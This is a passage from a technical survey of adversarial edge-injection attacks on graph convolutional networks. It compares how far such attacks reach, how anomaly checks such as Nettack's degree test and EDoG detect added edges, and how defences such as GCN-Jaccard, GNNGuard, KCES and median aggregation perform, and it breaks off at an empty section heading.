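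A third attack, adapted from the one by Dai and colleagues, computed the gradient for every pair of nodes in the graph, but including distant pairs did not help. On Pubmed, it needed 1,483 MB of memory and left the GCN with 15.8% accuracy after direct attacks, compared with 2.0% for SGA. Li and colleagues think the attack was weaker partly because the substitute model is so confident that its gradients almost vanish. SGA avoids this problem by dividing the scores by 5 before the softmax.

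SGA searches only near the target, but the attacker trains the substitute model on the full graph and needs a predicted class for every possible candidate. The results show only that searching near the target loses little once the weights are known, so they don't establish that a local view is enough.

### Fake nodes with and without a direct link

In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) tested direct links between the target and nodes that the attacker creates. They attacked each of 50 correctly classified targets using ten fake nodes with 20 edges in total. At the start, none, half or all of the fake nodes had an edge to the target, and an attack algorithm then chose the other changes.

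With the algorithm by Zügner and colleagues, a retrained GCN on Citeseer still classified 48.0% of the targets correctly when no fake node started with a direct link to the target, 33.6% when half did and 24.8% when all did. On Cora the figures were 42.4%, 35.2% and 32.4%. Two other algorithms showed smaller and less regular differences, and one of them did slightly better with half the fake nodes linked than with all. The algorithms could presumably add direct links later, so the comparison probably understates how much these links help the attack.

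In a stricter test, the attacker could not add any edges directly to the target. Wang, Luo and colleagues give the example of Facebook users who accept friend requests only from people with mutual friends. The attack still worked on some targets but was much less successful. The paper shows these results only in a plot.

These tests used the paper's own faster algorithm, which treats the degrees of existing nodes as unchanged when it chooses a fake node's edges. The paper justifies this by the size of the graph, but the error depends on the target's own degree. If a target has three neighbours, adding a fourth reduces the weight of each existing neighbour by 11% under symmetric normalisation, however large the graph is. The algorithm ignores this reduction, so it cannot choose edges to dilute the existing neighbours' influence.

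### Networks with more layers

Each extra layer extends an attack's reach by one hop. Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested this reach with POISONPROBE, an attack that changes one node's features and leaves all edges and the trained weights unchanged. In an $L$-layer network, a feature change works from up to $L$ hops away, one hop further than an added edge under mean normalisation.

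For each distance, Takahashi drew 200 random combinations of a target, a wrong class and a node to alter. An attack succeeded if the network assigned the target to that wrong class.

| Layers in the GCN | Cora-ML, node $L$ hops away | Cora-ML, $L+1$ hops | Citeseer, $L$ hops | Citeseer, $L+1$ hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 0% | 87% | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | – | 64% | – |

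On Cora-ML, altering a node three hops away worked for more than half the targets when the network had three layers and for none when it had two. The success rates of 8% and 6% on Citeseer should be impossible, since the altered node is outside the receptive field. Perhaps the network had given some of these targets the chosen wrong class before the attack.

The attack also needed larger changes when the altered node was farther from the target. To choose which node to alter, Takahashi scored each one by multiplying the reciprocals of the neighbour counts along its shortest paths to the target, which gives a value close to the random-walk probability. At two hops, the lowest-scoring nodes needed changes about 9 times as large as the highest-scoring ones on Cora-ML, and 18 times as large on Citeseer. This supports using walk probabilities for a trained GCN with ReLU. But the attack could change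 all of a node's features by any amount between 0 and 1, so its success rates are weak evidence of what a few edges could do from the same distance.

A deeper network lets an attacker add edges farther from the target, but those edges have little influence. Take a graph without cycles in which every node has four neighbours. In a four-layer network with mean normalisation, an added edge can start up to three hops from the target. A random walk from the target reaches a node three hops away in three steps with probability $(1/5)^3 = 0.008$, then crosses the new edge with probability 1/6, so the edge moves at most 0.13% of the total influence. An edge at the target can move more than a hundred times as much. In real graphs, several paths may lead to the same node, which raises the 0.008 somewhat.

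Meanwhile, more of the receptive field is likely to be out of sight. The next table gives the unobserved share in the same graph.

| Layers | Nodes in the receptive field | Unobserved share if the attacker sees one hop | Unobserved share if the attacker sees two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 48% | 0% |
| 3 | 53 | 58% | 29% |
| 4 | 161 | 71% | 40% |

The share grows more slowly than the number of nodes because the walk often stays at the same node or turns back. The share can even fall, as it did in the running example because the unseen nodes had no other edges.

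The number of nodes that the attacker has to check before choosing a new neighbour grows just as fast. In this graph, it is about 5 nodes per new neighbour with two layers, 17 with three and 53 with four.

### Why poisoning breaks the limit

If the owner trains the network after the attack, a distant edge can affect the target through the weights. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, give a formula for this. They designed Metattack, the poisoning attack mentioned earlier, which lowers accuracy on the whole graph. It treats the graph $G$ as a setting of the training process and computes how the output $f$ of the trained network would change if an edge changed. In simplified notation, the change has two parts:

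$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial G}$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained weights, which depend on $G$. The first term is the effect of the edge with the weights held fixed, and the distance limit applies to it when there is a single target. The second term is the effect of the edge on the weights, multiplied by the effect of the weights on the output. Every node shares the same weights, so this term can be non-zero however far the target is from the edge. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same division for newer networks and calls the two parts message propagation and parameter shift. It adds that when several edges change at once, the message-propagation effect can no longer be attributed to any single edge.

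The second term also has a distance limit. Training fits the weights to the labelled training nodes, so an edge can change the weights only if it can change the output for at least one of those nodes. Under mean normalisation, one end of the edge must lie within $L-1$ hops of a training node. This is a weak restriction. If a tenth of the nodes are in the training set, a node with four neighbours has a 41% chance of being a training node or next to one. In a two-layer network, about 65% of edges between two nodes with four neighbours each could then change the weights.

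Metattack's changes follow this pattern. When Zhan and Pei let it change 20% of the edges in Cora, it made more changes between training nodes than there were original edges between them. At 25%, it also made more changes between training nodes and other nodes than there were original edges between those two groups.

They also tested whether this concentration does more damage, using a simple attack that randomly removed edges within classes and added edges between them. One version spread the changes over the whole graph, while the other made all of them between or next to training nodes. With a budget of changes equal to half the number of edges in the graph, the concentrated version led to a 56% higher misclassification rate. With small budgets, there was little difference.

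An attacker with one target and a few edges is in the second situation. When Li and colleagues retrained the models, random changes at the target's neighbours lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 83.5% to 83.0%. A few distant edges would probably do even less, unless they happened to be next to an important training node. An attacker who sees only the target's surroundings could not search for such a node and would not know which nodes the owner had labelled.

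## What anomaly checks can notice

Added edges must lie at or near the target to affect its prediction, so they leave traces only in a small part of the graph. Whether a defender notices them depends mainly on what the defender can compare that part with. A defender who has an earlier copy of the graph can look for changes, but one who has only the current graph must look for nodes and edges that seem odd in themselves. Real graphs contain many of these even without an attack.

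| Trace | Statistic | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in degree | Number of neighbours now and before | An earlier copy, or dates on the edges |
| Shift in the degree distribution | Exponent fitted to all degrees, now and before | All degrees from an earlier copy |
| Links between dissimilar nodes | Features that both nodes have, divided by features that at least one has | The features of both nodes |
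| Lower homophily | Share of edges within a class | Labels or predicted classes |
| Changed clustering | Share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked | The current graph, plus an earlier copy to see a change |

### What certainty costs in visibility

In the running example, an attacker who cannot see the nine outer nodes needs nine added edges to be certain of changing the predicted class. Four are enough if the unseen nodes' effects cancel out. The table shows how adding four or nine edges changes the target's neighbourhood under mean normalisation, assuming $a$, $b$ and $c$ share the target's class and the new neighbours do not.

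| | No added edges | Four edges | Nine edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved share | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.138 |
| Degree of $t$ | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Neighbours in the target's true class | 100% | 43% | 25% |
| Nodes within two hops, including $t$ | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Clustering around $t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each added edge raises the target's degree by one, but the first lowers the unobserved share by 0.09, the fourth by 0.032 and the ninth by 0.012.

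A partial view makes the attack easier to notice. An attacker who knew that the unseen nodes cancelled out could stop at a degree of 7, but one who doesn't know this and wants certainty has to go to 12. The last few edges make the attack much more visible and add little dilution.

Nine edges also exceed the budget that Zügner and colleagues use for Nettack, their 2018 attack. That budget is the target's degree plus two, which is five changes in the example. Five edges succeed 75% of the time if each unseen node is equally likely to favour either class, but only 9% of the time if homophily makes the correct class four times as likely. Fang and colleagues' budget equals the target's degree, so it would allow three.

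These budgets are conventions among researchers, and exceeding one does not in itself trigger detection. They are also an uneven measure of visibility. An attacker who uses all of Nettack's budget to add edges raises a node's degree from 3 to 8, or from 100 to 202. The second increase is proportionally smaller but involves 102 new edges.

### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues considered a budget insufficient, because a graph can look unrealistic even after a limited number of changes. They therefore allow Nettack to make only those edge changes that keep the degree distribution close to the original. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, where the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent as

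$$\alpha \approx 1 + N\left[\sum_{i} \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \frac12}\right]^{-1}$$

The sum covers the $N$ nodes whose degree is at least $d_{\min}$. They fit one exponent to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to both lists of degrees combined. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under its fitted power law, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(\text{original}) + \ell(\text{altered}) - \ell(\text{combined})\big]$$

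A large $\Lambda$ means two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one, which suggests the graphs differ. Statisticians usually reject a shared distribution when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a $\Lambda$ above about 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.95 instead, so Nettack may only make changes that keep $\Lambda$ below about 0.004. They argue that someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate too often than miss it.

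Nettack still succeeded under this restriction. Without the restriction, $\Lambda$ rose as the changes accumulated, so the test does respond to unrestricted changes. But a defender needs the degrees from the clean graph to run the test, and Zügner and colleagues used it to restrict the attacker, not to detect attacks.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, do not require their attacks to pass the degree distribution test, for three reasons. First, the degree distribution is only one of many properties that could distinguish two graphs, and they see no particular reason to choose it. Second, it describes the whole graph, and its relation to the class labels around one node is unclear. Third, later experiments by Zügner and Günnemann showed that enforcing the test hardly weakens an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the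 test is a weak extra defence.

A rough calculation supports them. In a graph where $N = 2{,}500$ nodes count towards the test and the exponent is 2, about the scale of Cora-ML, a small change gives $\Lambda \approx r^2/(2N)$, where $r$ is the total increase in the logarithms of the degrees. Raising one node's degree from 3 to 12 by linking it to nine nodes with four neighbours each gives $r = \ln 4 + 9 \ln \frac54 \approx 3.39$ and $\Lambda \approx 0.002$. The graph passes even the very strict threshold, although the target now has four times as many neighbours.

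A graph can also fail this test through ordinary growth. Suppose it gains 80 genuine edges, about 1% of the total in Cora-ML, all between nodes with four neighbours. Then $r \approx 35.7$ and $\Lambda \approx 0.25$, more than sixty times the threshold. New nodes would change this figure, but a defender who compared two copies of a growing graph would mostly measure its growth.

The p-value is also hard to interpret because it is calculated as if the two lists of degrees were independent samples, whereas an altered graph shares nearly all its degrees with the original. Two independent samples from one power law would exceed the threshold 95% of the time, while two identical copies would never exceed it because $\Lambda$ would be zero. The threshold is therefore less strict for an attacker who adds only a few edges than the figure of 0.95 suggests.

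### One node's history

A check on the target's own history is much more sensitive, because the degree of $t$ rises from 3 to 12 and this increase is visible regardless of the data about other nodes. The defender needs the target's earlier degree or the dates of its edges, which a platform operator would probably have.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) say in *EDoG* that detection would be trivial for a defender who has the original graph. That is true if the attacker's edges are the only changes. In a live network, however, comparing the original graph with the current one shows every new edge. Most of these are genuine, and the defender still has to decide which are suspicious.

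Suppose an account gains friends at a steady average rate of one a year. If friendships arrive independently, the chance of at least four in a single month is about 1.9 in a million, so a platform with a million such accounts would expect about two false alarms a month. Nine new friends in a month would practically never happen by chance. The real number of false alarms would be much higher, since people make many friends at once when they start a new job or join a club. A defender would have to estimate the normal rate from data on how accounts grow, and compare copies of the graph from several dates to catch slower changes.

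Counting edges does not catch every attack. Gao and colleagues' attack replaces edges and so preserves the target's degree, but comparing the old and new lists of neighbours would show the replacements. In the running example, the attacker could also reduce the unobserved share by joining $a$, $b$ and $c$ to each other. The degree of $t$ would stay at 3, but the clustering around it would rise from 0 to 1. Without an earlier copy of the graph, a clustering of 1 would not be suspicious, because anyone whose three friends all know each other has the same value.

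*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) defines a broader measure of change called neighbourhood distortion. It compares the set of nodes within a few hops of the target before and after the attack. The distortion is one minus the fraction of nodes from either set that are in both. In the example, the two-hop distortion is $1 - \frac{13}{21} \approx 0.38$ after four added edges and $1 - \frac{13}{31} \approx 0.58$ after nine.

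Sharma and colleagues designed their attack to maximise distortion without knowing the model or its task. They suggest that defenders could look for links that strongly distort a neighbourhood, but this check would also flag many genuine links. If $t$ made one new friend who had 98 other friends, all new to $t$'s neighbourhood, the distortion would be 0.88, higher than after the nine-edge attack.

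### Traces in the current graph

A defender without an earlier copy of the graph can look for edges between dissimilar nodes or between different classes, but this is weak evidence that any single edge is malicious. Based on figures from Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of the original edges in Cora join papers of different classes, or about 1,390 in the version with 5,429 edges. If an attacker added nine more such edges and the defender investigated every edge between classes, fewer than 1 in 150 would be malicious.

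Counting each node's edges to other classes is more informative. If about a quarter of all edges join different classes and the edges are independent, a node with seven neighbours has about an 8% chance of having at least four from other classes. A node with twelve neighbours has about a 0.05% chance of having at least nine. In the example, four added edges would therefore not stand out, but nine would. In practice, edges between classes cluster at some nodes, such as interdisciplinary papers, so the real chances are higher.

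The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the target's true class. Xu and colleagues' detector starts with labels for only 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, so it has to use a network's predictions for the rest. A successful attack changes the target's predicted class, which can make its local homophily look normal. After nine added edges, nine of the target's twelve neighbours belong to its new predicted class. Having three neighbours from other classes would not look unusual, because 63% of nodes with twelve neighbours would have at least that many.

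Adding nine edges between classes barely changes the homophily of the whole graph. In Cora, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class would fall from 74.4% to about 74.3%.

Feature similarity does not depend on predictions, which is an advantage for the defender. However, it works only where genuine neighbours tend to be similar, so it is of little use on graphs like Chameleon. Mujkanovic and colleagues also point out that researchers often build a defence on a property that distinguishes the edges of one attack, typically Nettack, and that an attacker who knows the property can take it into account.

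Sharma and colleagues tested whether simple properties could reveal the edges that their attack prefers. For targets in Cora, they ranked the other nodes twice, once by a property and once by how much distortion would result from changing their edge to the target, then measured the correlation between the two rankings.

| Property | Rank correlation with distortion |
|---|---|
| Clustering around the other node | +0.25 |
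| Feature similarity to the target | −0.20 |
| Degree of the other node | −0.15 |

All three correlations are statistically significant but weak. The strongest explains only about 6% of the variation in the ranking. Sharma and colleagues think the correlation with degree may arise because well-connected nodes in Cora tend to have low clustering. They conclude that their attack may be hard to detect from simple properties. The test covers only one property at a time, so it does not rule out a detector that combines several.

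### EDoG, a detector that combines several traces

Xu and colleagues built such a detector, called EDoG, for defenders who have only the altered graph and do not know the target or the type of attack. It gives every edge a suspicion score using three methods.

- Link prediction estimates whether two nodes should be linked. It uses properties such as their common neighbours, the distance between them and the similarity of their features, along with a score from a GCN. An existing edge with a low predicted probability is suspicious.
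- A generative model learns to rebuild small parts of the graph one edge at a time. Edges that it is unlikely to generate are suspicious.
- Outlier detection describes each edge by the classes around its two ends, for example how many neighbours belong to the most common class and how many to the second most common. It also uses how often each end lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. It then flags edges that differ from most others.

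The generative model has to learn from a graph that already contains malicious edges. Xu and colleagues limit the damage by training it on the two-hop neighbourhoods of individual nodes. More than 99% of these neighbourhoods contained no malicious edges when the attacker had added only one, and more than 90% contained none in the larger attacks. One version of the method also uses link prediction to remove the most suspicious half of the edges before training.

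EDoG includes outlier detection because several malicious edges can make one another look normal. If a target has three neighbours in one class, a single new neighbour in another class looks odd. If the attacker adds three neighbours in that other class, link prediction and the generative model may miss them. The mixture of classes around the target is still unusual, and outlier detection can detect this. EDoG averages the scores of the three methods, but uses outlier detection only for edges between nodes with enough neighbours.

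The design relies on a trade-off between the number of added edges and how unusual they look. A few edges hardly affect what the models learn, so the models can still flag them as unlikely. Adding many edges can distort what the models learn, but it also noticeably changes the target's neighbourhood. An attacker who needs extra edges because of a partial view comes closer to this second case.

Xu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random malicious edge gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They tested on Cora, Citeseer and a company's private graph of 719 rules for checking transactions, and the table gives the averages over all three. ALD is an older method based on link prediction, and Katz counts the paths between two nodes, giving shorter paths more weight.

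| Attack | ALD | Katz | EDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added edge | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Several edges at the target | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Several edges elsewhere | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Up to 5% of edges added, no single target | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

According to the paper's abstract, the AUC is above 0.8 against all four attacks, but the results reach that level for only two. They fall short on the attack most like dilution, which has several edges at the target. ALD's score there is 0.43, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate the malicious edges as less suspicious than the genuine ones. This fits the idea that the malicious edges support each other.

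The average also does not show how much the scores differ between graphs. Against the attack without a single target, EDoG scored 0.97 on the private graph, 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, the last hardly better than guessing. The private graph is the only one that other researchers cannot check.

Detection was better when Xu and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the type of attack and could choose the detection method to suit it. When several edges were added to a target with more than ten neighbours, outlier detection scored about 0.91 on Cora and 0.92 on Citeseer. For targets with at most five neighbours, the chosen combination of link prediction and the generative model scored 0.83 on Cora and 0.60 on Citeseer. Targets with so few neighbours, including the one in the running example, need the fewest edges to dilute.

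The test was small, with 20 targets per real graph for the attack with several direct edges, 10 for the single-edge attack and 6 for the indirect one. Xu and colleagues included only targets that the attacks had successfully changed. This makes sense for measuring how well the checks detect harmful edges, but the scores may not apply to failed attacks.

An AUC of 0.76 also has limited practical use, because 24% of genuine edges would rank as more suspicious than a typical malicious one. In a graph with 5,429 genuine edges, an investigator working down from the most suspicious edge would examine about 1,300 genuine ones before reaching a typical malicious edge. With an AUC of 0.91, the number would be nearly 500. A score like this can narrow down a search or add to other evidence about one account, but deleting every edge above a threshold would remove many genuine connections.

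EDoG did better on artificial graphs. Its AUC averaged 0.92 over the four attacks on a graph in which a few nodes have very many neighbours, and 0.80 on graphs with edges placed at random. In both cases, the attack with several edges at the target was the hardest to detect. The higher average may be partly due to how Xu and colleagues built the first graph. They added each new node with a single edge, so the graph had no closed loops until the attacker created one, whereas real networks have many.

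An attacker who knows how EDoG works can try to evade it by adding only edges that it initially scores as harmless. In tests, this restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half in most cases. A detector can therefore weaken an attack without flagging any edges, because the most damaging edges are often also the easiest to detect.

However, this attacker was fairly simple. It chose from a reduced list of edges, using scores computed before the attack, and did not optimise against the detector while adding edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs an attack designed for the particular defence and tuned to be as strong as possible. EDoG was not among the seven defences they tested this way, so the low success rates remain weak evidence that the detector is hard to bypass.

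### How many accounts a defender has to check

A platform can also investigate individual accounts, which is expensive but more reliable than examining the graph's structure. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studies how many such checks a defender needs to find fake nodes.

In this model, the attacker creates at most as many fake nodes as there are genuine ones and links them to each other in any way. The attacker can also link them to at most $b$ genuine nodes, with any number of edges to each. The defender sees the resulting graph and can use resources to check whether a chosen node is fake. The defender needs some checks because the fake part could be an exact copy of the genuine part, and the defender could not tell from structure alone which was which.

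Bressan and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can find nearly all the fake nodes under certain conditions. Let $\gamma$ be the share of all nodes that the algorithm may misjudge, $\delta$ the probability that it fails and $n$ the number of genuine nodes. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the required number of checks is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + b\sqrt{\log n}\right)$$

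The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of genuine nodes that the attacker has linked to fake ones. The number of added edges does not appear in the formula. Bressan and colleagues consider this realistic, because an attacker can create fake accounts easily but has to work to get each genuine user to accept one.

The main condition is that the genuine graph is well connected. The fake nodes connect to only $b$ genuine nodes, and the algorithm looks for a large group with such a small boundary. If a large group of genuine nodes also had few outside contacts, the algorithm could mistake it for the fake nodes. So the proof requires $b$ to be much smaller than the smallest boundary around any large group of genuine nodes, though small groups may have boundaries of any size.

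The exact condition is very strict because the permitted $b$ shrinks with the sixth power of $\gamma$. For a million genuine accounts and an error of 10%, the limit on $b$ would be below one if the unstated constant in the theorem were 1. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the number of checks grows than for planning how many a platform would need.

The algorithm also offers little protection against an attack on a single target. Suppose the attacker in the running example uses 18 fake accounts, nine linked to $t$ and nine behind them, in a graph the size of Cora. With a permitted error of 1%, the algorithm could misjudge 27 nodes, so it could report no fake accounts and still count as accurate. A defender who already suspected that $t$ was the target would need only twelve checks to find which of its neighbours were fake. The algorithm also does not look for added edges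 between genuine nodes.

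## Defences that remove suspicious edges or limit their weight

Added edges reduce the weight of a target's old neighbours and pull its scores towards another class. Some defences stop only one of these effects. The main options are to delete suspicious edges before the network uses them, replace the average over neighbours with something harder to shift, or train the network on graphs that already contain misleading edges.

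### Pruning by similarity

Wu, Wang and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks tend to link dissimilar papers, and they based a defence called GCN-Jaccard on this finding. It uses the same measure of how many words two papers share, deletes every edge between papers whose similarity is at or below a threshold, and then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

If the filter removes every added edge in the running example, the unobserved share returns to 0.45. But deleting a genuine edge can help the attacker. Without the edge between $t$ and $a$, the share would be 0.40, because three of the nine unseen nodes would no longer reach the target.

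The filter restricts the pull more than the dilution. A new neighbour with features similar to the target's reduces the weight of the old neighbours as much as any other, so an attacker can still dilute with nodes that pass the filter. Such nodes usually favour the rival class less strongly. If the filter forced the attacker to use nodes at −0.5 instead of −1, no number of edges in the running example would guarantee a new prediction. But the filter may not be that strict. Chen and colleagues, who tried every single edge on Cora and Citeseer, set the threshold to 0 when they tested GCN-Jaccard, so one shared word would be enough to keep an edge.

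GCN-Jaccard loses little accuracy on clean data. In the same tests, its accuracy was 0.7 points below the GCN's on Cora, 0.9 points below on Cora-ML and slightly above it on Citeseer and Pubmed. It works by comparing node features, so it cannot be used on a graph without them, such as Polblogs.

GNNGuard (2020) applies a similar filter inside the network. Before each layer, it compares the current representations of linked nodes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It removes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the rest according to their similarity. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the developers' code differs from the GNNGuard paper. The code divides each similarity by the node's total, takes the exponential of the result, and mixes in the weights from the previous layer.

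The exponential makes the weights nearly equal. Suppose $t$ has three genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 and nine added ones with 0.1, just enough to pass the cutoff. The similarities sum to 2.1, so the genuine edges get weights of $e^{0.4/2.1} \approx 1.21$ and the added ones $e^{0.1/2.1} \approx 1.05$. Each added neighbour is a quarter as similar as a genuine one but gets 87% as much weight. If the layer took a weighted average, the genuine neighbours would have 26% of the weight, compared with 23% in a GCN with mean normalisation. This version of GNNGuard therefore relies almost entirely on its cutoff to defend against dilution.

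### Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization

Similarity pruning evaluates an edge by comparing only the two nodes it connects. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, instead measure how much an edge changes the difficulty of the whole classification task. Their defence, KCES, deletes the edges that change it most.

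KCES first averages every node's features over its neighbours, once, with symmetric normalisation. It scales the results to length 1 and calls them $\tilde x_i$. It then sorts the nodes into clusters with similar averaged features and uses the cluster numbers as stand-ins for the classes, so it needs no labels. For each pair of nodes, it computes

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde x_i \cdot \tilde x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde x_i \cdot \tilde x_j)\big)}{2\pi}$$

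which increases with their similarity when their features are non-negative, as word features are. With $y$ as the list of cluster numbers and $N$ as the number of nodes, the complexity of the graph is

$$\frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

Complexity is high when similar nodes have different labels. For example, in a graph of two nodes with a similarity of 0.5, the complexity is 3 if both have the label 1 and 6 if one has 1 and the other −1. At a similarity of 0.9, the two figures are 2.3 and 17.5. An edge between nodes of different classes tends to raise complexity because it mixes their features, which makes them more similar.

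KCES scores each edge by the absolute change in complexity when that edge is deleted, then removes the edges with the highest scores. The defender chooses what share of edges to remove, between 10% and 90%, by checking accuracy on labelled validation nodes.

Jia and colleagues derive the complexity from an upper limit on the test error of a simplified, very wide network. However, their theorem doesn't show that deleting high-scoring edges helps. The limit it gives for the error after a deletion is

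$$\sqrt{\text{complexity}} + \sqrt{\text{score of the deleted edge}} + \text{a small term}$$

which gets weaker as the score rises. The score also ignores whether complexity went up or down, so an edge that makes the task much easier can score as high as one that makes it harder. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments. On Cora and Pubmed, Metattack shifted the scores upwards. Deleting high-scoring edges preserved or improved accuracy, deleting low-scoring ones greatly reduced it, and random deletion was in between.

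The main tests covered Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Polblogs and Flickr, each under five kinds of attack made before training. One was Nettack, and the other four, including Metattack and random changes, could alter up to 25% of the edges. The table shows a GCN's accuracy with each defence on the three citation graphs.

| Graph and attack | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
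| Cora, none | 83.7% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Cora, Nettack | 57.8% | 76.7% | 62.7% | 82.2% |
| Cora, Metattack | 53.1% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Citeseer, none | 72.5% | 73.0% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 52.4% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 57.6% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 71.9% |
| Pubmed, none | 85.7% | 86.2% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 66.7% | 85.5% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
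| Pubmed, Metattack | 46.1% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 86.5% |

KCES had the highest accuracy of any method in 23 of the 25 attacked settings. The two exceptions were Nettack on Citeseer and Nettack on Flickr. Of the five attacks, Nettack is the closest to dilution because it changes edges at one target. Its accuracies are presumably measured on the targeted nodes alone, so they are not directly comparable with those for the other attacks.

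On the clean Flickr graph, the undefended GCN reached 56.2%, while KCES reached 76.3%. Many of Flickr's original edges apparently hurt the GCN, so some of the gains there don't come from countering attacks. On ogbn-arxiv, which has over a million edges, KCES fell from 69.3% to 58.6% under an attack built for large graphs.

KCES loses no clean accuracy in the table, even though it deletes at least a tenth of the edges (about 500 in Cora). If the attacker had added nine edges, nearly all the deleted ones would be genuine. KCES is also fast. On Pubmed, scoring the edges and training the GCN took 6.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the GCN alone and 415 seconds for GNNGuard.

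Heavy dilution could mislead KCES because KCES clusters the nodes after the attack. With nine added edges in the running example, the target's average includes four nodes of its own class and nine of the rival's. The clustering would probably put $t$ with the rival class, and $t$'s genuine edges would then be the ones that join different clusters. The Nettack tests provide little evidence on this because their targets all had more than ten neighbours, and targets with few neighbours are easier to dilute.

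Removing only some of the added edges would still help. If KCES deleted five of the nine added edges and nothing else nearby, the attacker would be left with four. The attack would no longer be certain to succeed, but it would still succeed half the time if each unseen node were equally likely to favour either class. Jia and colleagues expect KCES to help less in graphs with little homophily, because the clusters depend on averaged features.

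### Medians and trimmed means

Chen and colleagues leave the edges in place and change the aggregation. Their median network takes the median of each feature across the neighbourhood instead of a weighted mean. Their trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the values and averages the rest.

A median does not break down, in the sense described earlier, as long as fewer than half of its inputs are extreme. The trimmed mean of $n$ inputs breaks down once $\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1$ of them are extreme. Real features are bounded, so in practice we need to know when the result changes sign.

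The target has a value of 0.6 and its three neighbours have values of 0.4 each, as in an earlier example. The attacker adds neighbours with a value of −1, and the table shows the result of one round of aggregation.

| Added neighbours | Mean | Trimmed mean, $\alpha = 0.25$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.40 |
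| 4 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −1.00 |

The mean falls with every added edge and becomes negative at the second. The median does not change until the attacker controls half the inputs, and one more edge makes it equal to the attacker's value. Added edges do not gradually dilute the original neighbours' influence on the median, because those neighbours do not have a fixed share of the result.

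A threshold is not always better for the defender. In the two-layer running example, suppose each node has a single value, which is +1 for $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and −1 for each new neighbour and its further neighbour. If medians replace both averages, the result is +1 with three added edges and −0.5 with four, even if all nine unseen nodes are +1. Four edges therefore guarantee a change, whereas the mean requires nine. This is partly because each new neighbour combines the target's +1 with two values of −1, which gives −1/3 under the mean but −1 under the median.

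The median also makes the result before the attack less certain. Three of the five inputs at $a$ are unseen, so together they determine its median. The result for $t$ could be anything from −1 to +1, compared with 0.10 to 1.00 under the mean. These calculations follow from the aggregation rule, and no experiment here tests them on a trained network.

Robust aggregation did well in the experiments. Chen and colleagues ran Nettack on 1,000 test nodes per graph after training, with budgets of one to five edges, all attached to the target node. The table shows their robustness score converted to an average accuracy in which the result for five edges counts five times as much as the result for one.

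| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.7% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Cora-ML | 19.7% | 28.8% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| Citeseer | 13.2% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| Pubmed | 7.6% | 14.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% |

Both methods were better than GCN-Jaccard, but the attack still fooled the network in most cases, as the threshold predicts. A typical node in Cora has about five inputs, including itself, so five added edges are enough to supply half of the total.

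The two methods are almost identical in these tests because Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.45. For any node with at most nine neighbours, trimming 45% from each end leaves only the middle one or two values, whose mean is the median. Tests with a smaller $\alpha$ would show the effect of trimming more clearly.

Neither method reduced accuracy much on clean data. The median network was 0.1 to 1.2 points more accurate than the GCN on all four graphs, and the trimmed mean ranged from 0.5 points worse to 0.6 points better.

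### Training on graphs with added edges

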